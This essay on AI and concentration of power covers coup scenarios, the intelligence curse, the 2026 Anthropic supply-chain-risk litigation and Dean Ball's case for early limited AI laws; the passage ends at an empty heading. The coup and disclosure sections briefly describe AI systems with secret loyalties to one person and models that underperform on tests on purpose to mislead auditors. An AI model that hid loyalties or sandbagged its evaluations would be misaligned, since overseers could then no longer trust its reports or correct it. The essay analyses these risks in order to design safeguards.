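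One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI work into a single project and puts one man in charge. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it make every later system, including the army's robots, secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the robots surround the White House.

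A few people could seize power through AI only if many things went wrong together. Rivals with comparable AI could expose or resist a plot, and Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with only one leading project. Plotters would also need AI that reliably does what they want, which the tests of 2026 suggest is hard to build. Better control over AI makes an accidental takeover less likely, but it also makes AI more useful to a would-be dictator, so technical safety research cannot protect liberty by itself.

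### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even step-by-step progress in AI, without any hostile machine, could erode human influence over the main systems of society until the result was a catastrophe. Companies that replace workers and ministries that automate offices each act for ordinary reasons, but together they leave people with less bargaining power.

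*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on the incentives of powerful institutions. Its title alludes to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich countries to neglect their people because the government can live on oil money. To use invented figures, suppose a state takes 30 percent of what people earn. If $10,000 of schooling raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $50,000, the treasury gets back $15,000, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to build schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling adds only $10,000 to earnings, the treasury gets back $3,000, so the selfish ruler stops building schools and taxes the data centers. A government that can live on the output of machines might therefore lose interest in its citizens.

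A state that no longer needs its citizens' money has one less reason to listen to them. This is awkward for libertarians, who might otherwise welcome such a state because they want low taxes. Goldstein and Salib answer that people who own AI could threaten to withhold taxes, but this protects ordinary citizens only if many of them own some AI. If ten companies own nearly all of it, those companies would have nearly all the bargaining power.

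The oil countries also show that the curse is only a tendency. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it stayed one. Drago and Laine therefore want to "democratize institutions, bringing them closer to regular people" as AI grows more powerful. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the slow scenarios' assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. People who were losing their jobs and status might strike, riot or vote against AI while they still could, which might stop the process or bring on a crisis much sooner.

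### Cameras and protest in China

There is already evidence that AI helps rulers, though it concerns facial recognition, a much simpler technology, and predates modern chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition and the regime in China strengthen each other. According to ScienceBlog, the study compared 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database of events, with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

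Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. AI firms also gained, and MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and boosts the country's capacity to innovate. In this industry, the government's demand for control helped pay for innovation, contrary to the common liberal hope that repression will deprive a country of new technology.

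The database may miss protests that censors kept out of the news, and better surveillance could make censorship easier, so some of the apparent calm may reflect missing reports. A ruler who uses facial recognition also still depends partly on other people, because a camera can identify a protester but police officers have to make the arrest. The study supports the claim that AI reduces the number of helpers a ruler needs, but it provides little evidence about a ruler who needs none.

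### Anthropic and the Department of War

A revealing American case began as a contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and that the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human deciding each attack.

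In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill on its own, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records about people than its staff could read, and AI could read all of them.

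On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, and made two conflicting threats in case he refused. The department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the country and cutting it off from military work. Or Hegseth might treat the company as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

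Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. A four-page memorandum justifying the label followed on March 2. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, called the company hostile and the risk unacceptable. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

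The department had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the label under the first law, as well as Trump's order. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Her injunction left the department free to choose other suppliers (Lin, 2026). The Pentagon's technology chief said the ban remained in place, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026).

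On April 8, however, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the second law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

On August 27, Lin issued a final ruling for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. Once the department installed a Claude model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what anyone typed into it. Michael had warned the court on March 17 that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future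 versions. The government was also negotiating with Anthropic about using its newer Mythos model for sensitive work, and Lin thought these talks were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

### The government's case

The government's main argument was that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. This argument is a serious one for people who fear rule by a few AI owners. If every army depended on three companies, and each company could decide which operations were acceptable, a handful of unelected executives would have great power over national defense.

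The department also had practical worries. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. In 2025 this happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. More seriously, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the use.

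On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the reasoning. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the second covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that a good motive makes no difference under the second law. Anthropic said it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot use old versions forever. On free speech, the majority decided that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

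Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and did not cover a supplier that openly states and enforces its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the computer industry trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for leaving other contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

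In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, defends the department but agrees with Lin that the phrase "national security" must not end judicial review. However, he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of vital AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

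The case for elected control justifies refusing to buy Claude. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument does much less to justify forbidding thousands of private firms from dealing with Anthropic. The company expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if that order took effect. The government's lawyers later retreated from the order and, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

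On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November, the label under the second law was still in force.

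The dispute is evidence both for and against the charge of statism. The administration used its power against an AI company that it called "radical left", which is what critics of regulation fear. But no AI safety law gave it that power. It relied on general procurement laws and threatened to use a statute from the Korean War. Some of the critics also saw the danger and supported Anthropic. The Cato Institute joined a brief with two civil-liberties groups, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Dean Ball signed another.

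The dispute also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, and within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. A company's limits can restrain the state only if its competitors adopt them too, whereas a law against mass surveillance by AI would bind the government whichever supplier it used.

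### Measures that spread power

Forethought recommends rules for both companies and governments. Its analysis leads to four kinds of measure, each of which puts a different group in a position to object.

Disclosure to legislatures lets elected representatives know what the strongest systems can do, including systems that a company or agency uses only internally. A plot that depends on exclusive access becomes harder if several committees, with members of opposing parties, know that the access exists. Forethought also wants developers to report how they use their computing power, since a secret project to build weapons or hide loyalties in a model would need a lot of it. A model with a hidden loyalty could make reports misleading by deliberately doing badly on tests, so legislators would need their own technical staff and independent auditors to check the claims.

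Disclosure also has to come early. The first procurement law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees, and he did, but by then the label was already in effect. His letters did not describe the less drastic measures the department had considered, although the law required him to determine that none was reasonably available.

Whistleblower protection makes the people a plotter still needs more likely to expose the plot. In the invented example with ten officers, suppose that legal protection raises each officer's chance of doing so from 20 to 30 percent. The chance that everyone stays silent falls from 11 percent to about 3. With only two officers, it falls proportionally less, from 64 percent to 49. The protection is therefore most useful while companies and armies still employ many people in sensitive jobs. It also gives officials almost no new power over firms, because employees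 choose whether to speak. A good law would let employees report to a legislature or court as well as to the executive, since the executive may be plotting.

Legislative consent would require a vote before the government deployed AI in a major role, such as commanding weapons or screening the whole population. This restrains the state and places no burden on private developers, so a libertarian should find it the easiest of these measures to accept. Under current practice, Hegseth was able to issue a memorandum demanding "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. A consent rule would have put mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to a vote in Congress, whose members answer to voters, instead of letting the Secretary or Amodei decide alone. Legislatures do defer to the executive in emergencies, though, and Forethought expects armies to deploy AI without enough safeguards during crises.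 If consent expired after a year or two, the legislature would have to vote again in calmer conditions.

Forethought would also bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, and would require armies to buy such AI from several suppliers. If one supplier had built a secret loyalty into its systems, the other suppliers' systems could still resist.

AI that refuses illegal orders would restore something like the check soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on a crowd. Forethought wants developers to write such refusals into the rules that govern a model's behavior, and to have independent teams try to get around them. Deciding what is illegal is hard because lawyers disagree, a head of state can obtain a favorable legal opinion, and the AI may not know enough about the situation to judge. Armies may also distrust a weapon that can refuse orders, since they now rely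 on human operators to ensure that weapons are used lawfully.

A short list of flagrant cases would avoid much of this difficulty. Soldiers plainly may not arrest a legislature or stop an election. Such a list is also compatible in principle with the department's demand for "all lawful uses", since it would block only unlawful ones. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a problem, because if a developer's honest restrictions can make it a supply-chain risk, a Secretary could try to exclude a model for refusing orders that he considered lawful. Congress could prevent this by requiring all suppliers' models to refuse the orders on the list.

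A determined leader might remove many of these protections on the way to power. Forethought concedes this but believes the protections would still help, because leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. It adds that powerful people have good reason to want everyone restrained if they do not know who will end up in control.

### When safety rules concentrate power

Critics reply that AI safety policy creates the concentration of power it warns against, because licenses and pauses would leave AI in the hands of a few approved companies and the officials who approve them. Advocates of safety measures recognize the problem. Forethought lists government centralization and lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a leading project could extend its lead. *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast with Drago, covers the tension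 between centralized AI safety and democratization.

The objection is weak against disclosure and whistleblower protection, which take no decisions away from developers and reveal what insiders would rather hide. It is stronger against audits, because an auditor needs deep access to a model to find a hidden loyalty. A government that was the only auditor could use that access to steal the model, or could overlook loyalties that suited it. Several independent auditors, at least one of which did not report to the executive branch, would make both abuses harder.

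The charge applies better to licensing. If complying with a licensing law cost each developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and all the revenue of a startup that takes in $10 million. The government's discretion over who gets a license matters even more. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have done it far more easily by refusing to license its next model. Anyone proposing a licensing office has to explain how it would have acted in February 2026.

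How much power a safety law concentrates depends partly on its wording. One law required an "adversary," which gave Lin a reason to strike the label down. Another covered "any person," and the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under it on largely the same facts. A license that officials could refuse only on a few stated technical grounds, with written reasons and a prompt appeal, would concentrate much less power than one they could refuse whenever they judged that to be in the public interest. But a cap on the number of developers would concentrate power however carefully legislators wrote it.

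The effect of a pause depends on what it stops. If a rule halts training above a certain scale, smaller developers can keep working below it, and the leaders' advantage may shrink. If a rule forbids only the release of strong models, companies can go on building them for internal use. The public then loses access while executives and officials keep theirs, which is the exclusive access that Forethought fears. A pause that exempted military projects would give the state the same exclusive access. An advocate who cares about concentration of power should therefore prefer a pause on development that also binds the government over a pause on release alone.

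Restricting access to AI creates a conflict between safety from misuse and safety from concentrated power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company later extended access to government partners, and the National Security Agency began using Mythos. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from criminals is sensible, but it also leaves the tool with a company and an intelligence service. As a partial solution, Forethought proposes sharing such abilities among several independent institutions so that none has a monopoly. Limits on open-weight models sharpen the conflict, because a model that anyone can download is useful to attackers, but no company or official controls it.

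A single national AI project would concentrate power the most. It would end competition between developers, put the strongest systems behind official secrecy and give one chain of command authority over both research and its military use. Supporters want it to keep AI away from terrorists and rival states, and a merged project might be easier to guard, but it would also remove most of the outsiders who could notice a coup plot. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralization unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to set up protections against a coup by the project's own leaders before any such project begins.

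## Early limited rules as protection against later state control

Dean Ball thinks a narrow law, passed early enough, could keep the government from starting a national AI project or taking control of AI in some less visible way. He asks people who distrust the state to accept a little regulation to avoid much more of it. To agree with him, they have to believe that governments will come to see AI as a weapon, but they don't have to expect superintelligence.

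### The state will act anyway

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that legislators can define the state's role in AI narrowly if they act before the security agencies take notice. Ball expects the agencies to take notice once AI models can help people attack hospitals and power plants, because the same models could serve the country or its enemies. If nobody has settled what the agencies may do by then, they will use whatever powers they have. Ball expects them to keep the best systems from the public and share them only with people they consider worthy. In Ball's view, that would create an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of AI's benefits.

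Ball thinks most libertarians have chosen a worse strategy, which is to deny that catastrophic risks exist. Denial delays regulation briefly at best, because the risks keep getting clearer. When the agencies do act, the people who denied the risks will not have helped write the rules.

Ball borrows his summary of the goal from the economist Tyler Cowen. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), Cowen writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts any administration. But he warns that a federal government that feels it has no say "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants lasting methods of "perpetual interference" that help somewhat with safety and give governments some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much. If officials would take over because they felt shut out, regular briefings and audits might reassure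 them even if the audits prevented few accidents. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated could accept a law on those grounds.

In a column that he excerpted on Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen argued that the country regulated AI through an "off the books" system, in which the leading companies keep security officials informed of their progress. The companies try to show that their products are reasonably safe because they expect harsher, formal rules if the officials become alarmed. Cowen thought this had worked fairly well, partly because Congress is slow and knows little about AI. A law passed in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026, since few outsiders in 2024 worried about AI agents. But he thought the informal system could not last forever, because someone eventually demands a formal answer about what the rules allow.

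The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic looked to many people like the sudden move toward state control that Ball and Cowen feared. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) doubts that reading. He argues that officials who had concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers. Instead, the department punished one supplier over a contract. If he is right, a law about catastrophic risk would not have prevented the dispute. The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend a model fits Ball's forecast better, because officials acted out of fear of what the model could do.

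Wiblin also warns against moving from the prediction that the state will do something to the conclusion that it is entitled to do it, a mistake he finds in the technology analyst Ben Thompson's defense of the Pentagon. Ball does not make this mistake, since he regards a takeover as a calamity, but his strategy has a related weakness. If citizens make concessions whenever the state seems likely to take control, officials can win concessions merely by appearing threatening.

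Safety advocates may also be partly responsible for the alarm. Marginal Revolution quotes the commentator Rohit, who writes that an industry that keeps comparing its product to nuclear weapons and asking for oversight cannot be surprised when the Defense Department takes it seriously. He adds that the department made up its own interpretations because the industry had been "insufficiently prescriptive". His remarks give advocates reason to tone down their warnings and to ask for exact rules.

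### Steps short of ownership

People who imagine a government takeover of AI usually picture something like the Manhattan Project, with the state owning the laboratories. Soft nationalization, in which the state controls a private firm's decisions without taking ownership, is more likely and harder to notice. It can proceed by small steps, roughly in this order:

- Officials ask for briefings and early access to models, and companies agree because they fear something worse.
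- Officials attach conditions to contracts or permits.
- The government decides who may use a model, or which employees may work on it.
- Companies need approval for each release or large training run.
- The government takes a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, or chooses some of the directors.
- Officials decide what the company builds and for whom, while shareholders keep the legal title.

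The government could do much of this without new laws. Dwarkesh Patel, another podcast host, points out in *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) that the federal government controls permits for the power plants that data centers need, enforces antitrust law, and has contracts with the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. It could make dropping Anthropic an unspoken condition of those contracts. The Trump administration already obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy it.

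Outright ownership is less attractive to the state. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes Cowen's argument against it, which is that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and that governments have failed to scale advanced software projects and would struggle to match salaries in the tens of millions. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and buying a company as valuable as Anthropic would be enormously expensive. Courts seldom order compensation when the government merely restricts what owners may do, so control without ownership is much cheaper for the state and leaves the owners worse off than a purchase would.

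The early steps look harmless if freedom means non-interference, since nobody has ordered anyone to do anything, but worse if it means not being at someone's mercy. A company that shapes its products to please officials, without knowing what would displease them, is like the tenant with the kind landlord. Replacing that arrangement with a published rule and a right of appeal would leave the company freer, even though it adds a formal duty. This is probably the best reason for a libertarian to prefer a modest statute to Cowen's quiet system.

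### Private bodies between the state and the laboratories

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private organizations, rather than a government regulator, set safety and security standards for AI developers. A legislature would create a commission of officials from technical agencies and members appointed by elected leaders. The commission would license organizations that know the technology and are independent of the industry, and each would publish its own standards. A developer could sign up with one of them, which would then audit it every year.

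In return, nobody could sue a certified developer under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations.

Ball wants several private bodies to set standards because he expects a single regulator's rules to become increasingly complicated and expensive. If one body's rules did the same, developers could leave it for another. Competing bodies could also specialize, for example in open-weight models. They could change their standards faster than Congress changes a law, which partly answers Cowen's worry about outdated legislation.

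Under Ball's plan, companies can choose whether to take part, but the people their models harm cannot. If a certified developer was careless, though not grossly careless, and a criminal used its model to empty someone's bank account, the victim would lose the right to sue the developer. A strict libertarian could object that the state had canceled a valid claim to get a company's cooperation. Ball answers that a victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company either. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it. The example is a good argument against unlimited liability, but it does not cover a seller who knows that some customers plan a poisoning. Ball's plan also conflicts with Weil's, which relies on the lawsuits that Ball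 would block.

Because the plan is voluntary, though, it attracts developers only if existing law puts them at enough risk from lawsuits. Suppose, to use invented figures, that certification costs a developer $15 million a year. If the developer faces a 2 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment over misuse, the protection is worth $40 million a year and the developer signs up. If courts are so reluctant to blame developers that the chance is only 0.5 percent, the protection is worth $10 million and the developer stays out.

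LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. The competition that Ball expects to keep rules from growing could therefore also keep them weak. His proposed commission is supposed to prevent this by periodically relicensing the private bodies, but that works only if the commission can tell good audits from bad ones. LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts private auditors but wants them to verify developers' claims with deep, secure access to non-public information.

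Legislators have taken up several versions of the idea, mostly under the name "independent verification organizations". According to LawAI, Virginia ordered a study of them, and Connecticut created a pilot program for up to five of these organizations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. California's legislature passed a bill that sets up a framework for independent verification (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the model, still describes a system that AI companies opt into.

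But the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations, which would report to federal overseers. Within about fifteen months of Ball's paper, a voluntary scheme had become the model for a compulsory one. Verifiers who report to the federal government resemble government inspectors more than the buffer Ball wanted.

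### Three laws already on the books

The light rules American states have passed are simpler than Ball's plan. All three laws below focus on the largest developers. The dates and duties for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the starting date for Illinois's audits comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

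| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

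California's law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring an audit, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described in July as the only such requirement in an American AI law. The auditor must be independent and experienced, must get all the material it needs, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. If a federal standard matches the law's requirements on incident reports, risk assessments and audits, a developer can follow that standard instead, according to WSGR Data Advisor. A developer that chooses this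 route and then breaks the federal standard also violates the Illinois law.

The revenue threshold addresses one of Ball's complaints about earlier proposals. He objects to thresholds based only on a model's characteristics because today's most advanced model will soon be ordinary. As training gets cheaper, more and smaller companies cross a fixed computing threshold, so the law comes to cover them without a vote to extend it. Under a revenue threshold, a company has few duties while its revenue is small, however powerful its model.

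### What an early law can bind

A law might reduce the danger of emergency control by satisfying the public and officials, so that they demand less. It might also deny officials certain powers, so that a court can stop them if they go too far. Ball relies on both effects, but they require different laws.

The best American precedent for the legal effect is the 1952 Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him, six to three. Congress had considered giving presidents this power five years earlier and decided against it. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Congress has mostly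 been silent on AI. If a federal law set out when the government may restrict a model and allowed no other procedure, a president who ignored it would be acting against the will of Congress, as Truman was.

The three state laws cannot limit federal power. Federal law prevails over state law, so California cannot restrict what the Pentagon or the Commerce Department may do. A duty to publish a safety framework takes no power away from federal officials in any case. These laws could protect against emergency control only by reducing alarm.

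The three state laws may still shape a federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", which would write them into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Whether that would limit the government's power depends on what else Congress included. After the June order, AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* called for clear lines of authority, covering who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and how decisions can be appealed. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) adds that a president can undo executive measures as easily as he makes them, so a lasting solution must also bind the next administration.

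The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let the government step in when an imminent threat goes beyond existing standards, "subject to prompt judicial review". Ball's strategy is most delicate here, because a written emergency power subject to judicial review is better than an unwritten one but gives officials a power they might otherwise have had to fight for. Winter and Bullock likewise want governments to avoid overregulation now and build legal authority early. A libertarian should check whether any such bill also takes a power away from the government. If it doesn't, it may prepare the state to act but not limit how it acts.

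### Whether modest rules reduce the demand for strict ones

Researchers have tested the calming effect, though not on AI. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about companies that had voluntarily adopted fairly modest environmental programs, then measured how much government regulation the participants wanted. All three groups became less interested in strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

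*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, had already modeled why this might happen. The model starts from the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict law would be worth $50 million to its supporters and that campaigning for it would cost them $20 million. They would gain $30 million, so they campaign. But if companies voluntarily adopt safeguards worth $35 million to the same people, the law would add only $15 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. Maxwell and his colleagues also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where the threat of regulation was greater.

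These findings support part of Ball's case. They suggest that restraint short of strict regulation can satisfy people who would otherwise demand more, and that both voters and officials respond this way. But the experiments concerned voluntary programs, and a statute may lead people to see the problem as the state's responsibility. An industry-wide effort is also hard to achieve in AI, where some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that no American program covers.

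The model has a more serious problem if its figures change after a disaster. Suppose an AI-assisted attack raises the value of a strict law from $50 million to $500 million, while the voluntary safeguards are still worth $35 million. The campaign is now worth $465 million and still costs only $20 million. Modest rules reduce the demand for control in quiet times, but Ball is mainly worried about a crisis. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), the psychologist David Hagmann and his colleagues similarly found that people who heard about a mild green-energy policy became less willing to support a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told them how little the mild policy would achieve and made the tax look less costly. An AI accident would likewise show people how little a disclosure law achieves.

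### How rules grow

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, is the best-known account of the ratchet effect, in which governments keep some of their crisis powers after the crisis ends. The top rate of American income tax, for example, rose from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918, and had fallen only to 25 percent by 1925. Higgs thought the most lasting change was that people came to see a larger government as normal.

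Governments can also use old laws for new purposes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to stop commerce with Germany. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country.

Ball and Higgs agree that crisis powers are dangerous mainly because they can outlast the crisis. But the history of the 1917 law also counts against Ball's remedy, since a future president can stretch a narrow AI law as Roosevelt stretched that one. A commenter on Hyperdimensional had this worry about a planned White House order on reviewing models before release, and hoped it would be a light check that later administrations could not expand into full control.

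Rules can grow without a crisis. In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and his colleagues use Germany and California to show how early climate policies can remove obstacles to stricter ones, for instance by making clean technology cheaper. They recommend that governments use this as a strategy. A verification industry might similarly make stricter AI rules easier to adopt, because auditors would profit from every new requirement to hire them.

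After the Biden administration extended its AI chip export limits to most of the world, Ball (2025) called the controls "a case study in how rules beget more rules". But the Trump administration withdrew that extension four months later.

State AI laws have expanded a little too. California gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York gave them 72 hours, and Illinois then added audits. But so far legislators have settled on lighter rules than they first proposed. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire auditors and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 dropped both requirements a year later.

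A rough calculation, again with invented figures, shows how much the argument depends on Ball's forecast. Suppose that AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a security scare, and that without an early law the state responds to half of all scares by taking broad control. The chance of broad control is then 20 percent. An early law lowers the state's chance of overreacting to a scare from 50 to 30 percent, which cuts the overall chance to 12 percent. But even if no scare occurs, the law's rules have a 10 percent chance of growing into broad control, which adds 6 percentage points. The total is 18 percent, so the law helps only slightly. If the chance of a scare were below one in three, the same law would do more harm than good. A person who thinks the security agencies will mostly ignore AI should therefore reject Ball's argument, and one who thinks a scare is nearly certain should find it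 strong.

### Atoms and genes

In 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, American physicists working on nuclear fission voluntarily agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. The government then built its own bomb in secret, and after the war Congress had to decide what to do with the technology.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of the country's bomb-making material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen with no access to government files. The original bill had a section on spreading scientific information. While Congress was debating the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the senators rewrote the section to control information.

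Scientists who had campaigned for civilian control won a lasting change, as the army lost command of the program. But the rest of the history is what Ball fears. Private companies could not own reactors until a new law in 1954, and the secrecy rule is still in force. In 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine, for several months, from printing a journalist's article about the hydrogen bomb, even though it was written without access to secret documents.

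Genetic engineering started in private and university laboratories. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because the results might be dangerous. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into guidelines that bound only scientists at institutions that received its funding.

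The scientists' warnings did provoke politicians. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months, and in 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate it, none of which became law. Over the following years the institutes relaxed their guidelines.

The second history was probably a success for early limited rules to some degree. Yet Asilomar had advantages that AI lacks. No accident happened, and new research suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were much less dangerous than people had feared. The government had little military interest in the work, and it could enforce mild rules through its grants. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, and governments want their products for war.

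The nuclear case, however, is a poor guide to what an early narrow law would do, because in 1946 there was no private nuclear industry for a law to protect. The state already owned everything, and Congress mostly made that permanent. AI has thousands of private firms, several rival developers and customers who spend billions of dollars, all with reasons to resist a state monopoly. AI's military usefulness makes Ball's forecast plausible, but the size of the private industry makes his remedy more practical than it would have been for nuclear weapons.

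### A weapon made of vague words

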